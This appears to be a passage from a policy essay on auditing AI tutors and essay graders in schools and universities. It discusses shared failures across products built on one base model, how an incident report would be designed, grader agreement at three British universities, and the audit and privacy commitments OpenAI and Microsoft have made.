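| One product, while others on the same model succeed | That product's system prompt or software |
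| Every product on one base model, but no others | The base model |
| Products on several base models | A mistake the models share, or a faulty question |
| A product that passed the same question last month | An update to the model or the app |

A test of a few hundred random questions would probably miss a blind spot that affects 1 in 2,000 interactions. The best questions would come from mistakes that teachers have already reported, such as an AI tutor accepting a correct subtraction answer that a pupil reached by a faulty rule. The auditor would also have to keep some questions secret, or companies could adjust their products to pass the test.

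Existing education benchmarks can supply some material for finding shared failures. *Measuring the Professional Educational Competence of Foundation Models* (2026) compares several and concludes that they have improved testing of particular kinds of educational interaction but do not show whether models meet professional teaching standards.

Real student work is harder to share. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* provides all the human and machine marks but not the assignments, because students had agreed to their use only for that project. The questions also had to be withheld because the universities still use them in exams. Another university can therefore check the paper's calculations but can't run the same assignments through its own grader.

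A useful incident report would record the product, the date, the subject, what the student asked, what the AI replied and what was wrong with the reply. Schools would also have to report how many interactions they had with each product, since 25 reports could mean a common fault in a little-used product or a rare one in a popular product.

Getting schools to take part can be slow. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) describes a machine learning project in a national public school system that needed over six additional months to extend data collection to more schools, because the team had to negotiate approval and access at several sites. This may be easier in Greece. Its May 2026 rules for AI in secondary schools require a coordinator in each participating school and a procedure for incidents involving harmful content or data, according to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of an OpenAI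 report. The coordinators could file reports in a common format, though the summary doesn't mention one.

Some failures would never appear in incident reports. Researchers who tested ChatGPT's "teen mode" found that it failed to alert parents promptly to unsafe interactions (Klein, 2026, *ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes*). A parent who receives no alert doesn't know that one was due, so deliberate testing is a much better way to find this fault.

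An auditor has to connect records from different courses or schools to find out whether the same student is repeatedly marked down or wrongly flagged. The pymetrics study of hiring could link applications because the company gave each applicant a unique ID. But only about half a million of the 3.4 million applicants had applied more than once, and the rest could not be used to study repeated rejection. About 60% had no recorded race, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask, as Bommasani and colleagues explain.

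A ministry could replace students' names with codes before giving linked records to an auditor. US federal law lets schools share records without consent for certain studies and audits, under a written agreement. EU law still treats coded records as personal data for anyone who can match the codes to names, so the auditor would need a legal basis and safeguards.

An auditor can look for a shared failure by comparing the number of students marked down twice with the number expected by chance. Suppose 10,000 students each take two courses with AI graders, and human re-marking shows that each grader marked 5% of them a full grade too low. If the errors were independent, about 25 students (0.05 × 0.05 × 10,000) would be marked down twice, and the number would rarely exceed 40. If the auditor finds 150, the homogenization ratio, which is the observed number divided by the expected number, is 6.

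This does not show that sharing a model is the cause, since some students may write in a way that every grader undervalues. The auditor should also check similar students whose two courses use different models. If 100 in 10,000 of them are also marked down in both courses, the shared model accounts for only about 50 of the 150. Re-marking everyone's work would be expensive, but a random sample of 1,000 students would be enough to distinguish 15 cases from the expected 2.5.

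Averages can hide a problem at this step too. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audited five years of records from Barcelona's public employment service, covering about 497,000 cases in which a candidate was considered for a vacancy. Men and women fared equally overall, but there were substantial disparities at particular stages of recruitment. The researchers also found that the agency and its software vendor had different information about the system.

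### Does a test at one university apply at another?

An AI grader that agrees well with human markers at one university may agree poorly with those at another. The table shows how closely three models agreed with human markers in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, the October 2026 study of psychology assignments. Agreement is measured by quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

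| University | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Nottingham | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

If a regulator had tested the models only at Cambridge and approved the best one, it would have chosen the model with the lowest agreement at the other two universities. (By average error, the models were closer together and ranked differently.)

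Prompts did not transfer reliably between universities either. The researchers tried 27 versions of the marking prompt with each model and ranked the prompts at each university. The correlation between one university's ranking and another's ranged from −0.61 to 0.53, with a median near zero. Chance may explain some of this, because the comparison used only 27 to 87 assignments per university.

The universities also differed in how many high and low marks they gave, which matters because all three models were least accurate at the extremes. But that difference explained only about 12% of the gap in average error between Manchester Metropolitan and Cambridge. The rest came from larger errors on work with similar human marks, which could be due to the assignments, the students' writing or the human markers. Each assignment had only one final human mark, so the study can't separate a model's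 mistakes from inconsistent human marking.

The researchers conclude that validation done elsewhere "licenses nothing locally", and that a university should test an AI grader on its own assignments and retest it whenever the model changes. Certifying a model once therefore does not certify it for every use. But "nothing" is too strong for the faults they found, because all the models bunched their marks in the middle at all three universities. A test at any one of them would have given the others a useful warning.

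Other faults varied more between universities. At Manchester Metropolitan, 29 of 33 measures of the writing, mostly of features such as vocabulary and sentence structure, were more closely related to the models' combined marks than to human marks. At Nottingham, only 14 were.

A local test can be small if it only needs to find an average bias. At Manchester Metropolitan, Claude's marks were 3.4 points too low on average, and its errors on individual assignments had a standard deviation of about 10 points. With 100 human-marked assignments, the university could estimate the average bias to within about 2 points. It would need many more assignments to measure the bias against a small group of students.

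### The case for having one model to inspect

Sharing a model makes rare failures easier to find. In the example of the 50 schools, all 50,000 reviews covered the same tutor and were expected to find 25 cases. If the schools were divided equally among eight tutors with different blind spots, each tutor would get 6,250 reviews, and an equally common blind spot in one tutor would produce only about three cases. Hedden and Raghavan see a similar advantage in hiring, where a shared model can make discrimination easier to trace.

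The pymetrics study is the best practical example. The researchers could compare decisions at 156 employers because one vendor, pymetrics, held all the records. If each employer had used a different vendor, the researchers would have needed many agreements and a way to match applicants across systems. Their contract with pymetrics gave the company no power to edit, restrict or veto the research, but the researchers had to keep some company information confidential, and their access ended in December 2025.

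A shared model can also be easier to correct. In the British marking study, Claude was 3.4 to 4.2 points too harsh at all three universities. Adding 3.9 points to every mark reduced its average error from 7.4 to 6.7 points. GPT needed a smaller correction and Gemini hardly any, so universities that used all three would have to record which model marked each assignment. But a single correction won't always work, because one model's bias changed direction between grades in Estonia's trial exams.

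When all the schools use the same model, an auditor also can't find errors by checking where tutors built on different models disagree, and so has to rely more on teachers to notice wrong answers.

The advantage also depends on outsiders having access to the system. *TEAS* (2026), a proposed standard for educational AI, argues that independent third parties must be able to inspect a system without relying on tools the vendor controls or results it reports. If a provider refuses, a million students can end up using a model that nobody outside the company has examined properly.

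### What OpenAI and Microsoft have offered

OpenAI has endorsed independent evaluation in principle. In November 2026 it published a 21-page report on its work with governments, which it introduced in *Closing the AI guidance gap in education*. According to a Korean summary, *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서*, OpenAI tells governments in the report to arrange independent evaluations that suppliers cannot refuse, and says that activated accounts, use and satisfaction are not evidence of learning. The summary also notes that the report does not yet include measured learning outcomes and that OpenAI supplies the products it discusses.

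An evaluation of learning may not reveal a shared failure, because an AI tutor could raise a country's average mathematics score and still mislead the same small group of students every time. Governments would have to ask evaluators to look for such groups.

OpenAI is also developing tools that could make results from different places easier to compare. Its *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* describes a set of measures meant as a standard framework for long-term studies, and its *A consequential moment for AI and education* describes a research network that will develop common measures and study what works in different settings. These would make results easier to pool, but a supplier that designs the measures also influences which failures they can detect.

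Outside teams can get closer access to AI models than schools usually have. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. An education audit could use a similar arrangement to examine how a model behaves in tutoring products.

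Microsoft's promises mostly concern privacy and safety. On 2 December 2026 it published a guide for parents explaining how schools use its AI tools and what controls teachers have. The binding commitments date from September, when it agreed to contract terms written by the American Federation of Teachers, a large US teachers' union. Keierleber reports in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* that the terms ban the use of student or staff data to train models, prohibit chatbots designed to create emotional attachment and require notice of data breaches within 72 hours. Schools can end the contract and seek damages if Microsoft breaks the terms.

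Microsoft will offer the standards to every school district, according to *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate* (Gioino, 2026). By December, about two dozen districts had expressed interest, and Anthropic had adopted the same standards.

Critics doubt that the terms go far enough. Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who has campaigned for a moratorium on classroom AI, told Keierleber they were "a giant nothingburger" that did not address the effects on learning and well-being. The campaign group Fairplay praised the privacy protections but hoped they would not persuade schools that the products were safe and effective, or lawmakers that legislation was unnecessary (Verghese, 2026, *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft*).

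None of the contract terms Keierleber describes would require Microsoft to tell other schools about a wrong explanation or a biased mark. The contract would be a convenient place to add that duty, along with notice of model changes and permission for outside testing, because one clause could cover every district that signs. The terms also limit how much data Microsoft may collect, which protects students but could leave an auditor with fewer chat logs to study. To reduce this conflict, districts could keep a small, anonymised sample for audits.

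Even when audits are allowed, their results may stay private. New York City's law on hiring algorithms requires the employers it covers to publish bias audits, but a 2024 study cited in *Applied and Filtered* found that only 5% of the covered employers it examined had done so. Of the published audits, 96% reported passing results. Employers with worse results may have kept them private or decided that the law did not apply to them. An agreement for schools could avoid this by requiring, before anyone knows the results, that they be published.

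### How close education has come

The British marking study compared universities, but it tested graders that the universities had not deployed. In Estonia's AI Leap programme, students use the app being studied. The University of Tartu is working with Stanford University and OpenAI on a large randomised trial of the app, using students' chat logs among other data, according to Apolitical. The trial is meant to show how the app affects learning and under what conditions, but the logs could also help researchers look for mistakes that recur across schools.

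Because the trial covers a single app, it cannot show whether a fault comes from the base model or from the app's instructions. Researchers could find out by sending the questions that led to recurring mistakes to the base model without the app's instructions, and to other tutoring products. They would need an agreement that let them publish the results, since OpenAI is a partner in the trial and also supplies the model.

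No law yet seems to require such a comparison. The EU's postponed duties for high-risk systems will apply to one system at a time, and *TEAS* notes that educational AI has no certification process like the one for approving textbooks. Kathleen Creel told Stanford HAI in 2023 that software providers may not know their systems are all failing the same people, and that this was unlikely to improve without policies to encourage monitoring across systems.
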